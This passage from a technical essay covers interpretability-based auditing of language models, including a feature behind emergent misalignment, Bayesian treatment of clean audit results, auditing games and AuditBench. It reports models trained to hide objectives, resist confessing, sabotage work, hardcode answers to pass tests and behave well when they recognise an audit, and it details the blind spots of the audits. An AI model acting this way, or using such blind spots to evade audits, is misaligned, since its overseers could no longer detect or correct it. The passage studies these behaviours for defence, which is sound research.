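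The most powerful feature, named "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and in chat data on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, so the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malice, which shows that the misaligned models depend on it to some degree. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. In mixtures where only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature's activity had already risen while the behavioural score was still zero.

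The team ranked the features and scored the steering on the same 44 prompts, which is open to objection. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three features related to sarcasm were still in the top 100. Other groups have since provided more independent evidence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on four open models. By steering single features, they raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their original rates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed and ran matched random controls. This answers the concern that such features only describe a model that is already misaligned.

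Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a model could grade it, and they were comparing a model with a briefly fine-tuned copy of itself. Their claim that the mechanism exists is still solid, but the method may do less well when the search is harder.

### How a finding can be false

A clear label for a feature is weak evidence of a mechanism on its own. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights. The features scored about as well on interpretability as those from trained networks. Apparently, patterns in the input text can produce features that look meaningful even when the network hasn't learned to compute anything.

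A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, shared a clear theme. In a different dataset, the same neuron's top sentences shared another theme that looked just as clear. Each dataset covers only part of the space of possible activations, so the sentences furthest along a direction may share a topic because of the dataset rather than the neuron. A feature that looks like "deception" in honeypot transcripts might track deadlines in ordinary office email, which is why step 2 includes other kinds of text.

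Interventions in the real model can mislead too. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described how changing a direction can alter the output through a pathway that the model normally leaves dormant. A layer with three numbers is enough to show how. For an input $x$, let

$$h_1 = x,\quad h_2 = 0,\quad h_3 = x,\quad \text{with output } y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The model's real route runs through $h_3$. The number $h_1$ follows the input but has no effect on the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but never varies. Now suppose a researcher tests the direction $u = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ by replacing the activation's component along it with the value it has for another input, $x'$. This adds $(x'-x)/2$ to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the output becomes

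$$y = 2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$$

The model now behaves exactly as if it had received $x'$, so the researcher wrongly concludes that $u$ carries the input to the output. In fact, the intervention used the variation in $h_1$ to switch on $h_2$. Removing $u$ altogether would also mislead the researcher, because the output falls to zero. Testing the parts separately exposes the illusion, because replacing $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone changes nothing. In a real model, researchers can remove the part of a direction that later layers ignore and check whether the rest still has the effect.

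The coincidences that step 1 leaves in place need a statistical remedy. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted one from genetics and other fields that test thousands of variables at once. He took the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and asked which were associated with positive or negative film reviews. Each feature gets a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the reviews. A classifier then receives both sets. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives the copy, the score is

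$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature with no real association is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below $q$, the method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q$ set at 10%, 129 of the 512 features passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a feature can also miss the threshold because there were too few data. The guarantee also relies on a bell-curve model of the features' activity, which is questionable for dictionary features because most of them are exactly zero on most inputs. And the method tests association with a label, not effect on behaviour. It is useful for narrowing a long list of features to those worth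 intervening on, but a single feature passing is not enough to support a claim that a mechanism exists.

Natural language autoencoders pose a different danger because they produce fluent statements whether or not they are true. In 2026, another team trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the Claude-written descriptions used for the warm start matter. When they added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, training removed it within the first 12% of steps. When they had Claude write false descriptions instead, the finished autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as a normal one (70%). But 99.3% of its claims were implausible, meaning false or nonsensical as statements about the text. The normal autoencoder was only somewhat better, at about 92%.

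Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the descriptions are true. One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly, even when told to invent everything else, and reconstruction depends heavily on the final word. The test used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 does better, since about 64% of its claims about themes are true, though only about 24% of its specific details are.

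The Opus 4.6 finding holds despite this because it doesn't rely on reconstruction. If the autoencoder had merely learned to mention tests often, it should have mentioned them on ordinary coding sessions too. That tendency alone also wouldn't explain why mentions rose and fell when the researchers steered the model. A single description quoted from a transcript lacks both kinds of evidence.

### What a true finding leaves open

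A model can represent deception without being disposed to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. Words about deception appeared in the descriptions of its activations, and a hasty auditor could have reported finding a deception mechanism. But the words appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer, not before. A trace of the features involved showed that the model had worked out the sum before calling the tool and relied more on its own answer than on the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not planned to deceive.

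The toxic persona feature is another example, since GPT-4o had it before anyone fine-tuned the model on bad advice and was not malicious. To claim a disposition, researchers have to show that the mechanism becomes active and changes behaviour under conditions the model will actually meet, without their intervention.

Showing that a safeguard always works takes broader evidence than showing that a dangerous mechanism exists. Suppose the coding-assistant company finds a circuit that removes security holes from code. The circuit always works only if no input makes it fail, so support for that claim depends on how many kinds of input the company has examined. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing test-related features led to misbehaviour on the honeypots but not on the financial-crimes scenarios, where something else must have been enough to prevent it. If part of a model's good behaviour depends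 on recognising a test, that part will be missing in real use whenever the model correctly recognises that it isn't being tested.

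## Weighing a search that found nothing

The coding-assistant company has searched its model for a circuit that inserts security holes when a prompt names a certain customer, and found nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that result should reassure the company. Medical screening programmes and surveys that declare a herd free of disease use the same calculation.

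### From a clean result to a probability

Let $M$ stand for "the model contains the mechanism". The search has sensitivity $s$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the probability that it reports the mechanism in a model without it. A model with the mechanism therefore gives a clean result with probability $1-s$, and a model without it does so with probability $1-f$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(M \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{(1-s)\,P(M)}{P(\text{clean})}, \qquad P(\text{not } M \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{(1-f)\,P(\text{not } M)}{P(\text{clean})}$$

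Dividing one by the other cancels $P(\text{clean})$ and leaves

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If the company starts at 10% and its search has 60% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, finding nothing multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. The odds fall to 0.047, which is a probability of 4.5%.

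| Sensitivity | Multiplier on the odds | Probability left, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 8.6% | 46% |
| 60% | 0.42 | 4.5% | 30% |
| 95% | 0.053 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.011 | 0.1% | 1% |

For a clean result to lower the probability from 10% to 0.1%, the search needs a sensitivity of about 99%. An alarm from a much less sensitive search can still be informative. At 60% sensitivity, an alarm raises the probability from 10% to 57%, while a clean result only lowers it to about 5%.

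People disagree widely about the prior, and a search can't settle that disagreement. But the multiplier doesn't depend on the prior, so if a team publishes it, readers can apply it to their own priors.

False alarms matter little when they are rare. But if the search flags half of all harmless models, a clean result at 60% sensitivity leaves an 8.2% chance that the model is harmful, instead of 4.5%, because the search flags harmful models only slightly more often than harmless ones. Teams usually investigate alarms and dismiss the mistaken ones. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate should then both be measured for the whole procedure, including the review, since a reviewer who dismisses a real finding lowers the sensitivity.

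### Repeating the search

When searches are independent, the likelihood ratios for their clean results multiply. Three clean searches, each with 60% sensitivity, give a combined ratio of 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.075, which lowers the company's probability from 10% to 0.8%.

Three teams that use the same dictionary are not independent, though. If the dictionary has no unit for some feature the circuit relies on, all three will miss the circuit. When every team misses the same 40% of circuits, the extra searches leave the probability close to 4.5%.

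If a share $b$ of harmful mechanisms is invisible to every method in use, those mechanisms produce clean results as often as a harmless model does, so repeating the search can't bring the multiplier on the prior odds below $b$. With $b$ at one in ten, a prior probability of 10% can't fall below 1.1%.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted problems

Researchers estimate a search's sensitivity by planting a fault in copies of a model and having people or AI agents look for it without knowing what it is. They also need copies without a fault to measure false alarms.

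The number of copies tested limits the sensitivity a team can claim. To claim at least 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence, the team has to find the fault in all of 59 copies. Claiming at least 99% sensitivity with the same confidence takes about 300 copies without a miss.

In the best-known test of this kind, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a single model in 2025 to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the objective. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and it covers only one objective planted in one way.

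Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe how the model was trained. It read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. A reward model grades another model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate into recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor must find what connects these habits, and success in the earlier attempts depended heavily on access to the training data.

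People can't play such a game twice, because after one round they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, and under realistic conditions it found the objective 13% of the time. It tended to stick with its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once 43% of the time, so the agents probably missed the same things, or the pooling lost some of what they found. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, which may make the results unrepresentative.

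### The same game with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the game to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know of the original paper. They varied the agent's tools and counted a win if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

Agents with natural language autoencoders won some games without any access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to write a recipe, saw chocolate appear, and read descriptions of the activations that labelled this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits but none for the idea behind them. In the earlier work, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents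 as the model, and failed when its training text left those documents out. A company auditing its own model can't be sure that its sparse autoencoder's training text contains whatever taught the model to misbehave.

The website Noqta reports a success rate of 12 to 15% with natural language autoencoders and under 3% for the baselines. That is a large gain for a tool meant to find problems, but a search that finds nothing is still very weak evidence that no problem exists. If the tool has 15% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem only from 10% to 9%.

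The rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower still, because an auditor would have no earlier work showing which layer to use. The researchers trained these autoencoders just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Results from autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model referred to particular habits but not to reward models. The team had used a layer at that later depth to measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6.

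The agents sometimes did worse when they had access to more data. Those that could search only the pretraining text, which included the invented study, did better than those that could search all the training data. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and searched mainly there.

### AuditBench

Testing a search on a single planted objective can't show how much its sensitivity varies from one problem to another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted every behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it or on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained the models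 not to confess, either using only examples of evasive replies or also penalising confessions.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had the investigated model continue raw text outside the chat format from many varied openings written by a helper model.

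Tools that examine the model's internals were less effective. On the models that were easiest to audit, those trained on documents and on evasive replies, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, although they helped with particular behaviours. For one model that argued against AI regulation, chat alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, chat with a sparse autoencoder in 8, and the best tools in 15.

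How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest type.

Success also varied between behaviours. The agent used ordinary chat to find an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from Petri, a program that conducts long probing conversations with a model, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in only 37.

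These figures show how a clean result changes which problems deserve attention. If a model has a 5% chance of each of these two behaviours and a search has a 5% false alarm rate, one clean search by ordinary chat leaves a combined probability of 4.5%, more than nine-tenths of it from deference. A second clean search by the same method lowers the total to 3.2%, while using Petri for the second search instead lowers it to 1.8% if that search is also clean, provided that the misses are independent. A team with time for one more search should usually choose a method that is good at finding what the last one tends to miss.

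Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to reach the correct answer despite having good evidence. When they investigated a model that hardcodes answers to pass software tests, the sparse autoencoder showed closely related features about competitive programming formats, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, the agents never used it. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3% as agents pursued false leads. Sensitivity therefore depends on the whole investigation, including whoever reads the evidence, because a dictionary that contains the crucial feature doesn't help if nobody follows it up.

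AuditBench can't supply a false alarm rate, since every model has a planted behaviour and every run ends in ten guesses.

### A blind audit with harmless controls

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from tests of the five models' behaviour. A researcher who normally does this job in Anthropic's audits then had two hours to say which models were saboteurs.

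The researcher identified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. An audit based only on the agent's final report is therefore much less sensitive than one in which a person reads the transcripts.

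With only five models, the statistical uncertainty is large. Detecting three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on the other two models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also did not try to hide during audits. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit would probably catch an overt saboteur, which is a reasonable reading of the result.

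The table uses the success rates in these studies to calculate what a 10% prior probability would become after a clean result. It assumes a 5% false alarm rate for every study, though none of them established that rate.

| Search | Found the planted problem | Probability left after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on the 2025 game (Anthropic) | 13% | 9.2% |
| Many agents with pooled findings (Anthropic) | 42% | 6.4% |
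| Hardest AuditBench models, average over tools (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| All AuditBench models, best tool (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Animal-welfare behaviour only, ordinary chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 94% | 0.7% |

### When researchers know every feature

Audits of real models test tools, auditors and planted behaviours all at once. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders alone. Like the work of Korznikov and colleagues, it uses artificial activations, but it builds them from 16,384 known features in a space of 768 dimensions. These features are more realistic than those in most earlier tests of this kind, because some are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some are special cases of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog".

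They trained dictionaries of 4,096 units, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because real dictionaries are probably too small as well. They then treated each unit as a detector for the feature it matched best. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the unit fires, and precision is the share of the unit's firings on which the feature is really present. The F1 score combines them:

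$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best type of sparse autoencoder reached an average of about 0.88. If precision and recall were equal, it would miss about 12% of a feature's occurrences. Allowing more units to fire at once raised recall but lowered precision, so there were fewer misses but more false alarms.

This recall measures how well a unit tracks a feature that the dictionary has at least partly captured, which is not the sensitivity that Bayes' rule needs. A dictionary with 4,096 units for 16,384 features leaves at least three-quarters of the features without a dedicated unit. But if a feature has a unit and occurs a thousand times, the unit will almost certainly detect it at least once, even if the unit misses 12% of the occurrences.

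Explained variance was a poor guide to either problem. The type of autoencoder that explained the most variance matched the true features badly, and the type with the best match explained relatively little variance. A company therefore can't infer how sensitive its search is from how well its dictionary reconstructs activations.

Probes did better, with an average score of 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one for each of the 4,096 most common features, using correctly labelled examples. This favours using probes to search for a named mechanism, provided that the company can produce labelled examples of it.

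The test is close to a best case for sparse autoencoders because every feature is a direction, as the method assumes. Even the rarest features fire about once in 2,000 samples, whereas a backdoor might fire once in a billion tokens.

### From planted problems to natural ones

The company wants to know how likely its search is to find a circuit that arose by accident in ordinary training, or one that an attacker inserted. Its tests measure how often the search finds circuits that the company's own researchers planted, and that rate could be very different.

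Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that theirs come from brief, narrow training, and that Minder and colleagues found such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. The same 14 behaviours were more than twice as easy to find in one type of AuditBench model as in another, and nobody knows which type most resembles a naturally misaligned model.

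Auditors in an auditing game also know that there is something to find, so they keep searching when they find nothing at first, and they take weak clues seriously. An auditor of a real model may expect it to be fine and stop early. Including harmless models, as Treutlein and colleagues did, reduces this advantage, but faulty models would be rare in a realistic test, so it would need many more models.

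A capable model might also work against the search by behaving well whenever it recognises an audit, or by sabotaging work only when it is certain the work is real. Concealment inside the network is more speculative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may hold information it can't put into words, such as the trigger of its own backdoor. Natural language autoencoders might then miss a trigger that other tools could detect, which is an argument for using both.

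Average sensitivity may be higher than the AuditBench results suggest. The AuditBench models were trained to resist confessing, and a natural fault might come without such training. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would also probably find more, though it may have to audit stronger models. Neither point helps with the worst cases, because theoretical work shows that some planted faults can be undetectable to any efficient search.

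Doubt about this gap does most damage to the strongest claims. A search that finds 99% of planted circuits should take the company from 10% to about 0.1%. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the search is blind to natural circuits, the probability of a miss is not 1% but

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.109$$

A clean result then leaves about 1.3%, more than ten times as much. Planting thousands more circuits of the same kind wouldn't reduce that figure. To reduce it, the company would have to plant circuits in different ways and check whether the search still finds them.

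### When a clean result is worth something

A clean result from a general search for anything dangerous should change beliefs only slightly. In figures from 2025 and 2026, automated audits missed roughly half to four-fifths of planted behaviours, and these were behaviours that somebody had thought to plant. Such a search is still worth running because it may find something. But if a company's estimate of the chance that its model is dangerous falls from 10% to 6% or 8%, it shouldn't present the difference as evidence that the model is safe.

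The company is in a much better position if it asks about one named mechanism. It could plant the customer-specific fault in 60 copies of its own model, using several training methods and triggers, and mix them with harmless copies. The auditors would use the same tools and spend the same hours as in the real search. If they found 57 of the 60 with few false alarms, and the company allowed a one-in-twenty chance that they could not detect a natural circuit, a clean search of the real model would lower a 10% prior probability of such a circuit to about 1.1%. This reduction applies only to the kinds of security hole and trigger that the planted copies represent. A circuit that responds to something else would remain almost as probable as before.

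## Sampling features to bound how many are unsafe

Besides searching for one named fault, the coding-assistant company could ask how many features in its dictionary a reviewer would recognise as unsafe for any reason. Nobody has time to read millions of features, but a random sample of a few thousand can put an upper limit on the unsafe share.

### Choosing the population and defining "unsafe"

The company first has to decide which units to sample from. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has 33,554,432 units, of which only about 12 million are live, meaning that they activated at least once in a test of ten million tokens. Drawing a sample of the same size from only the live units gives a smaller upper bound on the number of unsafe units. But it could exclude the unit the company is worried about, because a unit that responds to a trigger found once in a billion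 tokens has a 99% chance of not activating during the test. Better training makes this choice less important. In the 16-million-unit dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, only 7% of the units did not activate in the same test.

Defining "unsafe" is harder, because a coding assistant needs some representation of security vulnerabilities to avoid them. The company could therefore define an unsafe unit by its effect, counting a unit as unsafe if raising it to the highest value it reaches on ordinary text makes the assistant insert a security hole in at least one of 100 tasks that it otherwise completes safely. Judging 3,000 units this way takes 300,000 runs, and the test would still miss units that do harm only in combination.

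Small changes in how a type of feature is defined can greatly change its measured share. Cho and colleagues applied automatic criteria to 3.9 million dictionary features to count those that fire on a single word. For GPT-2 small, the share ranged from 29.2% under their loosest criteria to 0.60% under their strictest. The share also depends on the denominator. Across all 12 layers, 364 features met their preferred criteria, which they report as 1.48% because they divide by the number of units in one layer's dictionary. Dividing by all 294,912 units gives 0.12%.

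A computer should then pick the units at random before anyone looks at them, and the company has to keep every picked unit in the sample, including those that nobody can interpret. Suppose reviewers can't decide about 300 units out of 3,000. Dropping them would restrict the claim to units that are easy to understand. Counting them as unsafe is the cautious choice, but it raises the upper limit on unsafe units to about 11% of the dictionary, or 3.7 million units.

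### What a clean sample rules out

If a share $p$ of the units is unsafe, the chance that $n$ random draws include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. If the true share were above the limit, fewer than one sample in 20 would come up clean. When the sample does contain unsafe units, say $x$ of them, the exact binomial limit is the $p$ that solves

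$$\sum_{i=0}^{x} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

A single unsafe unit raises the limit from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and five raise it to about $10.5/n$.

If 3,000 draws from the whole dictionary turn up no unsafe units, the upper limit on the unsafe share is 0.1%, or about 33,500 units. Drawing all 3,000 from the live units instead lowers the limit to about 12,000.

To rule out much smaller numbers, the company has to read a sizeable part of the dictionary. If $K$ of the $N$ units are unsafe, each of them escapes a sample of $n$ units with probability $1-n/N$, and all of them escape with a probability of about $(1-n/N)^K$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of draws needed:

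$$n \approx N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/K}\right)$$

The last column of the table gives the number of draws needed if the labeller, whether a person or a language model, recognises only half of the unsafe units it sees.

| Unsafe units to rule out | Clean draws needed | Share of the dictionary | Draws needed if the labeller recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 100,000 | 0.3% | 200,000 |
| 100 or more | 990,000 | 3% | 2 million |
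| 10 or more | 8.7 million | 26% | 17.4 million |
| Even one | 31.9 million | 95% | Impossible with one reading of each unit |

At a minute per unit, a reviewer needs 50 hours to label 3,000 draws and about eight working years to label 990,000. Samples larger than a few thousand therefore need automatic labelling, so the labeller's mistakes matter more.

### Mistakes by the labeller

If the labeller recognises only a share $r$ of unsafe units, the limit after a clean sample rises to about $3/(rn)$. With $r$ at one half, the limit after 3,000 clean draws is 67,000 unsafe units instead of 33,500. If this labeller checks the entire dictionary once and finds nothing unsafe, that rules out five or more unsafe units at 95% confidence, but not fewer. The chance of missing all five is 3% if the mistakes are independent, while a single unsafe unit would be missed half the time. Labelling everything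 again helps only if the labeller makes different mistakes the second time.

The company can estimate $r$ by mixing in units it already knows to be unsafe. If the labeller recognises 45 out of 50, $r$ could be as low as 80%. Allowing for that raises the limit after 3,000 clean draws from 0.1% to 0.125%. The combined claim holds with only 90% confidence, because either of the two 95% limits might be wrong.

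*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) shows how badly a labeller can fail without such controls. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts protein structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick which one of five stretches of protein did not activate a given feature. On 20 controls where the right answer depended on a single type of amino acid, it succeeded 17% of the time, no better than guessing, because a setting limited its replies to 16 tokens. Allowing 512 tokens raised its accuracy to 97%.

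Even the repaired labeller relied heavily on one clue, which amino acids were highlighted. In the main experiment, a simple rule that used only this clue got 36.3% of answers right, compared with 34.3% for Claude. A labeller that depends on surface patterns may do well on obvious controls and still miss unsafe units without an obvious pattern, so the controls need to include difficult cases.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained a dictionary of 16,384 units on a reward model and had GPT-4o and human annotators rate 500 random units for relevance to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's ratings matched the human ratings for over 80% of the units and never differed from them by more than two points. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't measure $r$. If five of the 500 units were unsafe, a labeller could miss all five and still agree with people about the other 99%.

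A labeller that works on one dictionary may also miss nearly all the features it should find in another. The main detector used by Cho and colleagues, which examines a unit's strongest activations, found almost no single-word features in LlamaScope, a published family of dictionaries, because converting these dictionaries to another format had changed their activation values. A second detector, which compares each unit's direction with the model's representations of words, found 2,872 candidates in one LlamaScope set, all of which fired on their expected word at least once. With the first detector as labeller, even a very large random sample would have appeared to contain almost no such features. False positives do less damage, because reviewers can check each flagged unit with a slower test.

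### Uniform, stratified and weighted samples

All of this assumes a uniform sample, in which every unit has the same chance of selection. Such a sample estimates the share of units that are unsafe, so a unit that fires in every sentence counts as much as one that fires once a year.

The company could instead divide the dictionary into groups and sample each separately. Suppose a quick automatic screen marks 120,000 of the 12 million live units as suspicious, and reviewers label 1,500 units from this group and 1,500 from the rest. If they find no unsafe units, the suspicious group contains at most about 240. A uniform sample of 3,000 would have included only about 30 suspicious units, far too few to establish that limit. But the limit for the whole dictionary rises to about 24,000, twice what a uniform sample gives, because reviewers label only half as many units from the much larger group.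 Stratifying is useful if unsafe units are concentrated among the suspicious ones.

Jedryszek and Crook's data show how a screen that takes little work can raise the share of features of interest in a sample. They judged 141 rarely firing features from one layer of Boltz-1, and 17 (12%) passed the odd-one-out test, which is compatible with a true share of about 7 to 19%. Of the 17 features that had a reasonably similar counterpart in other training runs, 9 passed, compared with 8 of the other 124. The 12% rate applies only to features in the range of firing rates they sampled, a range they chose after an earlier sampling design had found nothing.

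The company can also weight units by how often they activate. It draws random tokens from real use and, for each token, picks one active unit at random and labels it. This estimates the share of the dictionary's activity that involves unsafe units, which is closer to what users encounter. If nearly 300 units are active on each token, as in the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, a limit of 0.1% on that share still allows an unsafe unit to fire on almost one token in three. The method also has practically no chance of selecting a unit that fires once in a billion tokens.

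Weighting by causal effect means favouring units whose removal most harms the model's predictions, so the sample estimates how much of the measured influence passes through unsafe units. Delisle and Tan found a serious problem with such rankings, which is that on average 47 of the 50 most influential units in a GPT-2 dictionary had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 units chosen at random. They traced this to the single direction that holds most of the variance in some models, which each run reconstructs from a different set of units. These units make up about 1% of a dictionary's live units, but their share of the total effect is up to 66 times their share of live units.

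A company using this design would use many of its draws on them. Delisle and Tan found that when they excluded the units aligned with that direction, at most 4% of the live ones, the top 50 in the resulting ranking recurred 77.5 to 96% of the time. For a safety claim, sampling the excluded units as a separate group would be better than ignoring them. This design also gives a backdoor almost no weight if researchers measure effects on ordinary text, where the backdoor does nothing.

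### Targeted search

Researchers who only want to find unsafe features can do better than sampling at random. Shi and colleagues ranked the units in their dictionary by how differently they fired on the preferred and the rejected responses in safety-related training data. GPT-4o rated most of the top 100 units near the maximum of 5, while its ratings of 100 random units were spread much more evenly. The team ended up with 32 safety-related units.

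That number is a minimum, because a dangerous unit that fires equally on both kinds of response would rank low and the labeller would never see it. Not all 32 are unsafe, because some safety-related units represent good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

Templeton and colleagues selected features differently for the two purposes. They chose the features they describe in detail because they were easy to interpret, and they warn that these are not representative. To compare dictionary features with neurons in general, they drew 100 of each at random. A random sample of 100 with no unsafe features would support only a very weak safety claim, since it would still allow for about 31,000 unsafe features in their smallest dictionary, which has a million.

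The company can combine the two methods by running the targeted search first and then sampling at random from the remaining features. If the sample contains no unsafe features, the company can bound how many remain. Any unsafe feature in the sample also shows what kind of feature the search misses.

None of the studies by Cho, Shi, and Jedryszek and Crook was designed to bound the number of unsafe units in a dictionary. They are useful mainly as examples of how to count, rate and sample features, and of what can go wrong.

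### Why the limit covers only the dictionary

A bound on the number of unsafe units in a dictionary does not bound the number of unsafe features in the network. The dictionary fails to reconstruct part of the activations, and its units may not be the right things to count. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) shows that inserting some units from a larger dictionary into a smaller one improves the smaller one, which had therefore been missing information. It also shows that units can break down into simpler ones. A dangerous mechanism might therefore appear as one unit in a small dictionary and ten in a larger one, which would change the count without any change in the network.

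Judging units one at a time can also be misleading. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the units active for a noun such as "shovel" with those active for a more specific phrase such as "yellow shovel". Some of the noun's units switched off for the phrase, so the phrase did not simply add units for the colour to those for the noun. A reviewer who has judged two units separately may not know what happens when the model processes both concepts together.

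The features in a dictionary also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries of 131,000 units for the open model Llama 3 8B that differed only in these starting numbers, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so they weren't just noise.

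*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) studied this in more detail with 96 dictionaries trained on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 units and was trained on the same data in the same order. For each unit in one dictionary, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a unit pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the units reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

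The difference between 75% and 30% probably reflects both dictionary size and how the two teams matched units. EleutherAI, an AI research group, reports that larger dictionaries have a larger share of units that don't recur. Delisle and Tan found sharing rates of 44 to 68% across ten models. With a dictionary of 34 million units, the company should expect a second run to produce a substantially different list.

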